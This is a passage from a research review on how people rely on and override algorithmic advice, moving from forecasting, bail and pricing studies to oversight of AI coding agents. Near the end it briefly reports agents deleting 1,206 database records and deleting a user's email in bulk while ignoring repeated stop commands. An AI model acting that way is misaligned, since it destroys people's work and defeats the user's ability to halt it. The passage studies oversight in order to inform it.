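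The researchers told managers that if their forecast missed by more than 10%, the board would question their competence and they would have to justify the error in writing. Some managers could avoid writing the justification by leaving the recommendation unchanged, which in effect let them blame the adviser.

| Adviser | Average change when managers could not shift blame | Average change when they could |
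|---|---|---|
| Marketing expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI | 5.18% | 5.99% |

Managers stayed closer to the expert's poor forecast when they could blame the expert. Only managers who felt comfortable interacting with AI systems did the same with the AI's forecast. When these managers could shift blame to the AI, they changed its forecast by 4.48% on average, compared with 6.85% for the others. The researchers used managers' comfort with such systems as a measure of the AI's social competence.

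Laziness alone can't explain the difference between the advisers. Some managers may have wanted to avoid writing 200 characters of explanation, but leaving the AI's forecast unchanged would have saved them the same effort. Aschauer and colleagues argue that managers doubt their superiors would hold an AI responsible. The evidence is weak because only 23 managers were in the group that could blame the expert, and the difference between the advisers fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

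If the result holds up, people could be leaving advice unchanged as much because they can blame the adviser as because they think the advice is accurate. McLaughlin and Spiess modelled how the fear of being blamed for overruling an algorithm raises reliance on it. The result would also limit this effect at work, since managers might expect little protection from blame when they follow an AI's advice.

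### Scoring reliance against the right answer

None of the measures described so far shows whether a person relied on the algorithm at the right times. Raees and Papangelis review several newer measures that do, mostly for tasks in which each answer is right or wrong. Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions, sees an AI's answers and may then change their own.

| First answer | AI's answer | Questions | What the person does |
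|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | Keeps their answer |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches to the AI's answer in 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps their own answer in 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Keeps their answer |

The older approach counts every wrong answer that matches the AI's as over-reliance. The AI was wrong on 30 questions, and this person gave the same wrong answer on 23 of them, so the older approach counts 23 cases of over-reliance. In 20 of those cases, they had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer, so the AI misled them only three times.

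In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that avoid this problem by counting only disagreements. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong, here 7 out of 10, or 70%. Of the 22 studies in the review, ten used the first measure and nine the second. An approach from Cabitza and colleagues also covers cases in which the person and the AI first agree, so it would record harm if someone abandoned a correct answer that the AI had just confirmed.

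These measures rely on hindsight, which can make them unfair. In the example, the person got 60 questions right without help, the AI got 70, and the person got 69 after seeing its advice. Someone who couldn't tell which of the AI's answers were wrong would have done best to follow it every time and get 70 right. Their relative self-reliance would then be zero, which looks like a complete failure of judgment.

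The measures also work poorly for tasks that lack a single right answer. For numerical forecasts, researchers can instead check whether people's final forecasts are more accurate than their first ones, as Tse and colleagues did. Text from a chatbot is harder to score, because it may be partly right and people may keep some of it and rewrite the rest. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have done little to measure reliance on generative AI, or in settings where people can change or contest an AI's advice.

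## Overrides in working organisations

Employers usually decide whether to adopt a forecasting or pricing algorithm, and their staff then decide case by case whether to change its output. Unlike participants in most of the experiments described so far, staff often know things about a case that the algorithm doesn't. Staff overrides still made results worse on average in some organisations, though they improved results in others. Even where overrides made results worse on average, researchers found some people or products for which they helped.

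### Bail decisions and unseen outcomes

To evaluate an override, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. If a judge releases a defendant whom an algorithm recommended detaining, the court learns whether the defendant returned for trial and whether they were arrested again. But if the judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. A simple comparison of results therefore leaves out many of the cases in which the judge and the algorithm disagreed.

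Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk from facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall. The law required them to consider only the risk of misconduct, which meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

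The method relies on the court's near-random assignment of cases, which gave different judges similar defendants. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, so their results show roughly how all such defendants behave when free. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate the misconduct rate if a judge had released everyone below that score. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the 85% with the lowest scores had been released. Matching the release rates matters because a judge may agree with the algorithm about who is riskier and override it only because they are willing to release more people.

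At the same release rates, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm, a difference equal to about 15% of the average rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release, although that figure has a wide margin of error.

Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct. The estimated rate if they had released everyone was 14.7%, which implies that the defendants they detained were less risky than those they released. The gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, but it doesn't suggest that the judges were good at identifying dangerous defendants.

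Without the near-random assignment, the same records would have shown almost nothing. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all or none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct. Many organisations have such records but no random assignment. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

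The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The better judges overrode it about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so counting overrides would not have shown which judges were better. By contrast, Angelova and colleagues cite a study of hiring by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which managers who more often overrode recommendations made worse hires.

The judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones put more on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

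### Blocking overrides at random

A company can avoid the problem of unseen outcomes by blocking some overrides at random and comparing the results. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens et al., 2024) reports two such experiments at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. An algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who specialise in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override it, but only by lowering the price. They apply the same discount in every country, although demand varies. Their overrides covered about 7% of prices.

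The first experiment involved 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. To limit the financial risk, the company included only the half of the proposed overrides that looked worst in its own forecasts of profit margins. Blocking them raised prices by 30% and cut sales by 65%, but increased profit by 237%. That increase was probably measured from a small base, because one half of these items lost money when the overrides went ahead.

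The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days, and included overrides across the full range of predicted quality. Among the items that managers had marked down, blocking the override raised prices by 14% and cut revenue by 38%, with no clear effect on profit overall. Blocking the half of overrides that the company's forecasts ranked as better reduced profit, while blocking the other half seemed to increase it, though that increase could have been chance.

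Huelden and colleagues suggest that the company's algorithms could identify good departures from their own prices because the pricing algorithm has safety limits, such as a maximum price change per week. A manager's override can go beyond those limits. In some cases, the manager may want a larger discount that the forecast also supports, but only the manager can apply it. The researchers did not test this explanation. If it is right, some of the most profitable overrides came from managers who agreed with the algorithm's forecast, and counting those overrides as distrust would be a mistake.

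Blocking discounts left a lot of stock unsold, and the two-week experiments may also have been too short to show what it costs to clear that stock later.

Two experiments in the spare-parts trade had opposite results. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, merchants at a retailer of replacement car parts could override the decisions of a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They reduced it for mature and declining products but increased it for products whose sales were still growing.

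In the later experiment, reported in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele studied merchants who could change the demand forecast used by an inventory algorithm. Profitability was 4.92% higher than with full automation. The difference may be because these merchants contributed what they knew about demand, while the algorithm still worked out how much stock each store should hold. This is only a guess, since the two experiments may have differed in other ways, but a company could test it by letting some staff change the inputs and others change the final decision.

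### Changing a forecast by the right amount

An adjustment in the right direction can still make a forecast less accurate. If an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units and actual sales are 120, raising the forecast by less than 40 improves it, but raising it by 50 makes it worse.

The appendix by Kesavan and colleagues extends this rule to many forecasts. Changes that don't affect the average bias reduce squared error only if, for each unit of change, true demand differs from the algorithm's forecast by more than half a unit on average in the direction of the change. A change based on no useful information scores zero on this measure and only adds error. The figures for the spare-parts merchants imply a score of about 0.87, well above the 0.5 needed to reduce error. Making each change about an eighth smaller would have reduced their error slightly more.

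Demand planners, who forecast sales so that companies know how much to make or order, often do less well. They usually start from a computer's forecast and adjust it for events such as promotions. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found that upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones. Upward adjustments were also more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

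Later research on larger datasets has mostly produced similar results. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of products. Downward adjustments, particularly large ones, usually helped, while upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse. They found little evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to irrelevant cues.

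*Light-touch forecasting* (2025) reports more favourable results for planners. In two case studies with more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions, planners were good at choosing the direction of a change and the size of a downward one, but weaker at choosing the size of an upward one. This may be partly because a planner can lower a forecast of 100 units by at most 100 but can raise it by any amount.

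Large changes probably help more often because planners need a definite reason to make them. Someone who cuts a forecast in half may have heard that a major customer is leaving, while someone who trims it by 2% may only be reacting to last week's sales. An uninformed change of 2 units also adds, on average, only a hundredth as much squared error as an uninformed change of 20, so the main drawback of frequent small changes may be the time they take. *Light-touch forecasting* proposes a method that uses planners' judgment much more sparingly. The method was about as accurate as more traditional ones, and in an online experiment it reduced the time people spent on planning by 38%.

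Companies can also correct the adjustments afterwards. If a planner's upward changes are usually twice as large as they should be, the company can halve them and keep their direction. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that applying a statistical correction for bias to the adjusted forecasts improved accuracy. This works much like the caps in the student task, but planners can still make large changes when they have good reason to.

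### When staff know more than the algorithm

Overrides are most likely to help when the algorithm has little relevant data. A new product, for example, has a short sales history, but a merchant may know why customers are buying it. In the second spare-parts experiment, merchants' changes cut the average squared error by about 60% for growing products but barely changed it for established ones. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, similarly reports that managers could improve forecasts by selectively overriding them when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain.

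Growing products made up only 3% of the range in the spare-parts experiment, so most of the gain in profit had to come from other products. The 10% of products that had earned the most in the previous year accounted for about two-thirds of the net gain, and the top 20% for nearly all of it. Merchants' changes reduced profit on some of the less profitable products. A company could therefore have kept almost all of the benefit by asking merchants to review only the top 20%.

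The merchants were not this selective. They changed the forecasts for 82% of established products with high margins, where their changes increased profit, and for 79% of those with low margins, where their changes did not. Similarly, participants in the Zurich experiment changed very inaccurate forecasts about as often as other forecasts. But the merchants did adjust the high-margin forecasts by more, 17% on average compared with 13% for the low-margin ones.

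Unlike the Zurich participants, the bail judges had information that the algorithm ignored, such as signs of mental illness noted in reports. Most of the judges still did worse than the algorithm, so extra information is not enough to make overrides useful. People also have to know which parts of it predict the outcome, and bail judges get poor feedback on this because they never see how the defendants they detained would have behaved.

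College advisers can gather extra information by talking to students. *Discretion in the Loop* examines a programme at Georgia State University that used algorithmic alerts to flag students at risk of falling behind. Five specially trained advisers held 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave each student, such as correcting a class schedule or suggesting career counselling.

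The researchers compared students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm, such as school grades and test scores. If advisers had relied only on those data, the help they gave these similar students should have been unrelated to how well the students later did, unless the help itself made a difference. The researchers found a connection for five kinds of help. They estimate that about two in three of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm didn't have. The advisers' notes support this, since they often mention students' money problems, career goals and personal circumstances.

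However, the same connection would appear if the help worked equally well for everyone and the advisers had chosen students at random. The paper proves that records of this kind alone can never establish that staff chose well. The university ran a randomised trial in which the programme raised graduation rates by 7%, but the trial compared the whole programme with ordinary advising, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the alerts and how much from the advisers' judgment. The researchers also had no access to the algorithm's past predictions, so they couldn't calculate how often advisers departed from them.

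### Why an override rate is not a measure of trust

The field studies don't show that staff who rarely change an algorithm's output trust it, or that frequent changes are a sign of trouble.

| Setting | How often staff changed the output | Average effect of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bail decisions | 18% of cases | Misconduct rate 2.4 points higher |
| Online fashion prices | About 7% of prices | Higher revenue, no clear effect on profit |
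| Spare-parts forecasts | 72% to 82% of products in the groups reported | Profitability 4.9% higher |

The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the staff who made the most changes had the best results. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) shows more clearly why people depart from recommendations. It examines a system that recommends prices for end-of-season sales at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain. One manager in each country makes the final pricing decision. In a 2008 trial in two countries, the system had increased revenue from these sales by 5.8%. Yet in the winter of 2010, managers accepted only 61% of its prices in countries where Zara owned the stores, and 46% in countries where franchises ran them.

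Most of the managers' changes were price cuts. Before Zara introduced the system, managers had typically cut a price when they expected stock to be left over at the end of the sale. The system was designed to maximise revenue, which can mean leaving some stock unsold. Managers seem to have kept following their old rule. In the countries where Zara owned the stores, they were about 1 percentage point more likely to depart from the recommended price for each extra week that a group of products would take to sell out. A manager who wants to empty the shelves will override such a system's prices even if they think its sales forecasts are excellent.

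Zara then began showing managers a measure of the revenue they had earned, which had no clear effect. A year later, it added the same measure from the previous year's sale for comparison, and franchise managers' acceptance of the recommendations rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to that of the other managers. Zara made each change for everyone at once, so the comparison wasn't randomised. But the pricing method stayed the same, so managers most likely began to pay more attention to revenue. They may also have come to trust the system more, and we can't distinguish these two explanations from the acceptance rate alone.

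High acceptance is just as hard to interpret. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out that a manager who sets the recommended price may have had that price in mind already. A manager may also accept a recommendation because changing it takes effort. In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) studied hotel managers who set room prices with an algorithm's advice. The managers received so many recommendations that they found it hard to adjust prices, according to *On the strategic interaction of AI advisors and human managers*, a summary from PLUS, Wagner's university in Salzburg.

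In Garcia and colleagues' model, this effort leads to biased recommendations. Suppose a room is priced at €100, the best price is €106, and the manager only makes changes of at least €10. The manager would ignore a recommendation of €106, so an algorithm designed to earn the most might recommend €110 instead. A manager who overrides this recommendation may be correcting an exaggeration. The researchers conclude that this arrangement leads to worse prices, and estimate what hotels could gain by letting the algorithm set prices itself.

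Fear of blame also affects how often people override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. The judges' opinion of the algorithm probably did not rise before the vote and fall after it.

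The same motive can make judges more lenient. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail decisions that judges made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright argues that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging to judges because they bore less of the responsibility, which fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model.

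Worries about job security could have the opposite effect, since an employee who accepts every recommendation may look unnecessary. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest something similar about the managers of Zara's own stores, who worked alongside each other at headquarters and may have felt they had to prove themselves. These managers departed from the recommendations more often when they had more prices to set, while franchise managers in the same situation departed from them slightly less often. The evidence for this motive is weak, because the two groups differed in many other ways and nobody measured how secure the managers felt.

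Override rates also depend on who has to use the system. In the 2016 student task, the adherence figures left out people who had rejected the model. Zara required the managers of its own stores to use its system, so managers who would have refused it are still in the data, and their rejections count as overrides. A workplace could therefore record more overrides than an experiment even if its staff trusted the algorithm just as much. Franchise managers were free to ignore the system, and some may have departed from the recommended price without ever looking at it.

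## Usage records and surveys of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, as well as answer questions. (The agents in the economic models were people.) People who give an agent a task can choose how closely to control its work and can change that choice along the way, so most real arrangements mix delegation with adjustment. Usage records make it easy to count how often people approve an agent's actions automatically and how often they interrupt it, but neither number is a good measure of trust.

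### Four ways to supervise an agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The developer can approve or reject each command before it runs, ask for a draft of the new code and edit it, watch the agent run and stop it if it goes wrong, or do something else and look only at the result. These four modes differ in the same five features as the experimental designs.

| Mode | When the person chooses | Change allowed | Output seen before choosing | Output seen by those who decline | Alternative |
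|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Before every action | Accept or reject | The proposed action, but not its effects | The proposed action | Another proposal, or doing the step oneself |
| Edit a draft | Once per draft | Any | The whole draft | The whole draft | Writing it oneself |
| Let the agent run, with a right to interrupt | Once per task, then at any moment | Stop or redirect later steps | Nothing at first, then the steps so far | Whatever the agent did before the stop | New instructions, or finishing the task oneself |
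| Review only the result | At the start and again at the end | Any change to the result, none to side effects | Nothing at the start | The finished result, if they reject it at the end | Doing the task oneself |

Editing a draft is close to freely adjusting a forecast. Reviewing only the result is like all-or-nothing delegation at first, but the developer can still discard the work. In most of the forecasting experiments, people who rejected the algorithm had to rely on their own judgment. A developer who rejects a command can have the agent try something else, so rejecting a command usually means overriding the agent, not refusing to use it.

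### Approving more and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on records of millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at the time asked permission for each action unless users changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

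Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between an instruction and its next stop), while more experienced users did so in about 9%.

The rates of automatic approval and interruption can both rise without any change in trust. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 20% of turns and the user always notices. A user who approves every action can refuse when the agent asks, so they never need to interrupt. With automatic approval, they have to stop the agent while it is working. If they use automatic approval in 20% of their sessions, they will interrupt 4% of turns, and if they use it in 40%, they will interrupt 8%. Their opinion of the agent and the number of mistakes they catch are the same in both cases.

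Anthropic gives much the same explanation and adds that experienced users may be better at judging when to step in or may attempt harder tasks. The trends may also partly reflect differences between people. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before Anthropic published the study, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been unusually willing to let the agent run from the start.

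People interrupt AI agents for many reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7% came when users had enough help to continue alone, which doesn't suggest distrust.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent dataset collected at Stanford, contains almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. But after about 46% of prompts, they waited until the agent had finished and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Counting only interruptions would miss about nine-tenths of users' objections.

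Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote more than 99% of the code they kept as when they shared the writing with it. People can therefore let an agent do nearly all the work and still closely control what it produces.

Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, but Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The developers in the Stanford data are early adopters working on public projects, so they may not be typical.

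### What a 97% approval rate means

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. Approval alone seems a poor measure of trust, since these rates would suggest very different levels of trust in the same agent.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. People probably know more about what they want than about whether a particular command is right, so in terms of the two-forecast model, they keep control where they have private information.

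Most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that users are careless. OpenAI has a separate AI system that can review requests from its agent Codex in place of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that this system approves around 99% of the requests it reviews.

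Approval rates also depend on which actions require a user's approval. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stayed within a restricted area where no permission is needed, and the other 720 would have required approval. An approval rate for Codex therefore covers a small and unusually risky share of its actions, and isn't comparable with the rate for an agent that needs approval for every action.

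To measure whether people pay attention to an agent's requests, researchers have to know which ones should be refused. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, and one of the ordinary requests was replaced partway through with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session but about 5% among people who had already seen 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is a better explanation for this drop than trust, because seeing fifty harmless requests gives people some reason to trust an agent more but little reason to approve an obviously dangerous command.

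The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check, although the decline over the session is hard to dismiss.

Frequent approval requests can push people to delegate more than they otherwise would. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who give Codex full access, write very broad permission rules or approve commands they don't fully understand, because the interruptions frustrate them. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. Some of these users may have decided the agent was safe, while others may only have wanted to avoid the requests.

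On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, except for users who had already chosen another setting. A rise in automatic approval after that date could reflect the new default more than users' opinions.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026, 70.2% of individual Codex users had requested at least one task that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% had requested one that would take more than eight. The estimates come from an AI model and don't show how closely users supervised the work. One large request is also weak evidence of trust, since a user who can discard the result risks little by trying.

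### What developers say they do

Surveys can cover habits that usage records don't capture. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without looking closely. These included reading secret files and running destructive commands.

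Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly more careful about its actions. Among them, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. Many of the careful code reviewers would therefore have seemed cautious in a study that measured only code review, but trusting in one that measured only approvals.

Developers who knew about security or privacy problems with agents weren't more cautious either. Of those who knew of at least one incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy users may still learn about more incidents, and these results don't show that the knowledge made anyone less careful.

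The independence developers gave their agents depended more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, accounted for 2.1%. Most of the rest is unexplained. An organisation that compares two teams' use of agents may therefore learn more about the people than about how well the agents suit their work.

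Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This is reliance without much trust, and in a usage record it would look the same as confident acceptance.

### What people say they would hand over

Two studies from November 2026 asked people about tasks beyond programming. Their main questions about delegation concerned hypothetical tasks, so the people answering did not give up any control.

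*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person considered one task from each area. For each task, they were asked to suppose that an AI system could do it completely, and then to answer "how much of the task would you want it to do?"

| Answer | Share of responses |
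|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

In 69% of cases, people wanted some but not all. An all-or-nothing question would have forced these answers to one extreme or the other. The average preference also varied by area. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount), it was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support.

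People who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with about 0.47 points more on the automation scale, after the researchers accounted for many other factors. People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted somewhat less of it. That worry is separate from whether the agent would do the job well, so a person can trust an agent to write a birthday message and still want to write it themselves.

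Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work but a person stays involved or has the final say. In written answers about how the AI should do the task, 66% asked for help or collaboration and 48% asked it to carry out work itself, with some asking for both. Only 8.8% explicitly asked to review, approve or override what it did. The question didn't ask about approval, so many more people may have wanted it, but the answers are weak evidence that most did.

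The other study, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured more directly how people react when an AI gets more control. Its 121 participants, from the US and the UK, first read three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. They then chose which adviser, if any, they would use for new tasks. They chose none 12% of the time when they would only consult the adviser, 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and 38% when it would act for them.

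The 27% for drafting is hard to compare with the other figures because the drafting tasks were different. The consulting and acting questions covered the same six tasks, including answering a hostile public comment and screening job candidates. The advisers and participants were also the same, yet refusals tripled when the question changed from consulting to acting. Most of the people who refused to let an adviser act presumably thought its advice worth hearing, so their refusal doesn't show that they had no confidence in its judgment. They may have doubted that it could carry out the task well, or wanted to keep responsibility for the task.

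People also seemed to want different things from an adviser and a delegate. When choosing whom to ask about a dilemma, they most often picked an adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured (40% of choices). This preference disappeared in the later tasks. People may find a challenging opinion useful when they are free to ignore it, but welcome it less from a system that will act on it. The change in role may not fully explain the difference, because the two parts of the study also used different tasks and participants couldn't see the advisers' replies to the new ones.

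Records of actual delegation don't depend on hypothetical answers, but they omit what people chose not to delegate. The Indian Express' *AI agents can do your tasks* describes a study of hundreds of millions of interactions in 2025 with Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent. People mostly delegated mundane tasks, such as editing documents, searching for products and managing account settings. The records can't show whether people distrusted the agent with more serious tasks or had never thought to ask.

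### How agents differ from forecasts

A forecast is a number, so researchers can measure how far a person moves towards it. Most of an agent's work has no such scale. The nearest equivalent for a coding agent may be the share of its code that developers keep, which was 59% in the Stanford records. But these developers usually had no first version of their own to compare with the agent's, and the share doesn't measure how important their changes were, which can be considerable even when they change only one line.

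A high share of kept code can also have opposite explanations. Developers kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues point out that the code may have been better or the developers less careful. The code written almost entirely by the agent introduced about three times as many security weaknesses per line as the shared code, which is a reason to doubt that it was better.

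Checking also takes time. Someone can read a forecast in a second, but 59% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), which reports OpenAI's usage figures, describes software results as comparatively easy to verify because people can run a program to see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort.

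On Anthropic's service for companies that build their own agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. The effort of checking may explain the difference, because complex tasks take more steps and approving each step becomes impractical.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends heavily on whether someone can undo the damage, even when the developer's trust in the agent stays the same. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds, and a developer always thinks one command in 1,000 is harmful. If the harm would take an hour to repair, the expected loss is 3.6 seconds per command, so even a perfect check isn't worth making. If the command would permanently destroy 100 hours of work, the expected loss is 360 seconds. A developer who catches 13.6% of harmful commands, like the average tester in Anthropic's experiment, would save about 49 seconds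 per check on average, while one who catches only 5% would save 18 seconds, less than the 20 seconds the check takes.

Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions on the same service were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But a long task can involve hundreds of actions, and a person who approves them one at a time may not see their combined effect. Huang (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that a series of plausible steps can add up to a disaster that nobody authorised. In one of Huang's examples, an entrepreneur had worked with a coding agent for eight days when it deleted 1,206 records from a database of contacts.

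Being able to interrupt an agent helps little if the agent doesn't stop. Huang also describes a researcher at Meta whose agent began deleting her email in bulk and ignored repeated commands to stop, so she had to shut the process down by hand. Interrupting an agent also doesn't recall a message it has already sent. In the forecasting experiments, by contrast, participants who could adjust the algorithm's forecast did so before the forecast had any effect.

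When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more independence, 66% of the 175 usable answers mentioned more reliable work. But 59% mentioned limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of what it was doing, or a way to undo its mistakes. Adding an undo button might therefore lead people to delegate more even if they thought the agent was just as likely to make mistakes as before.
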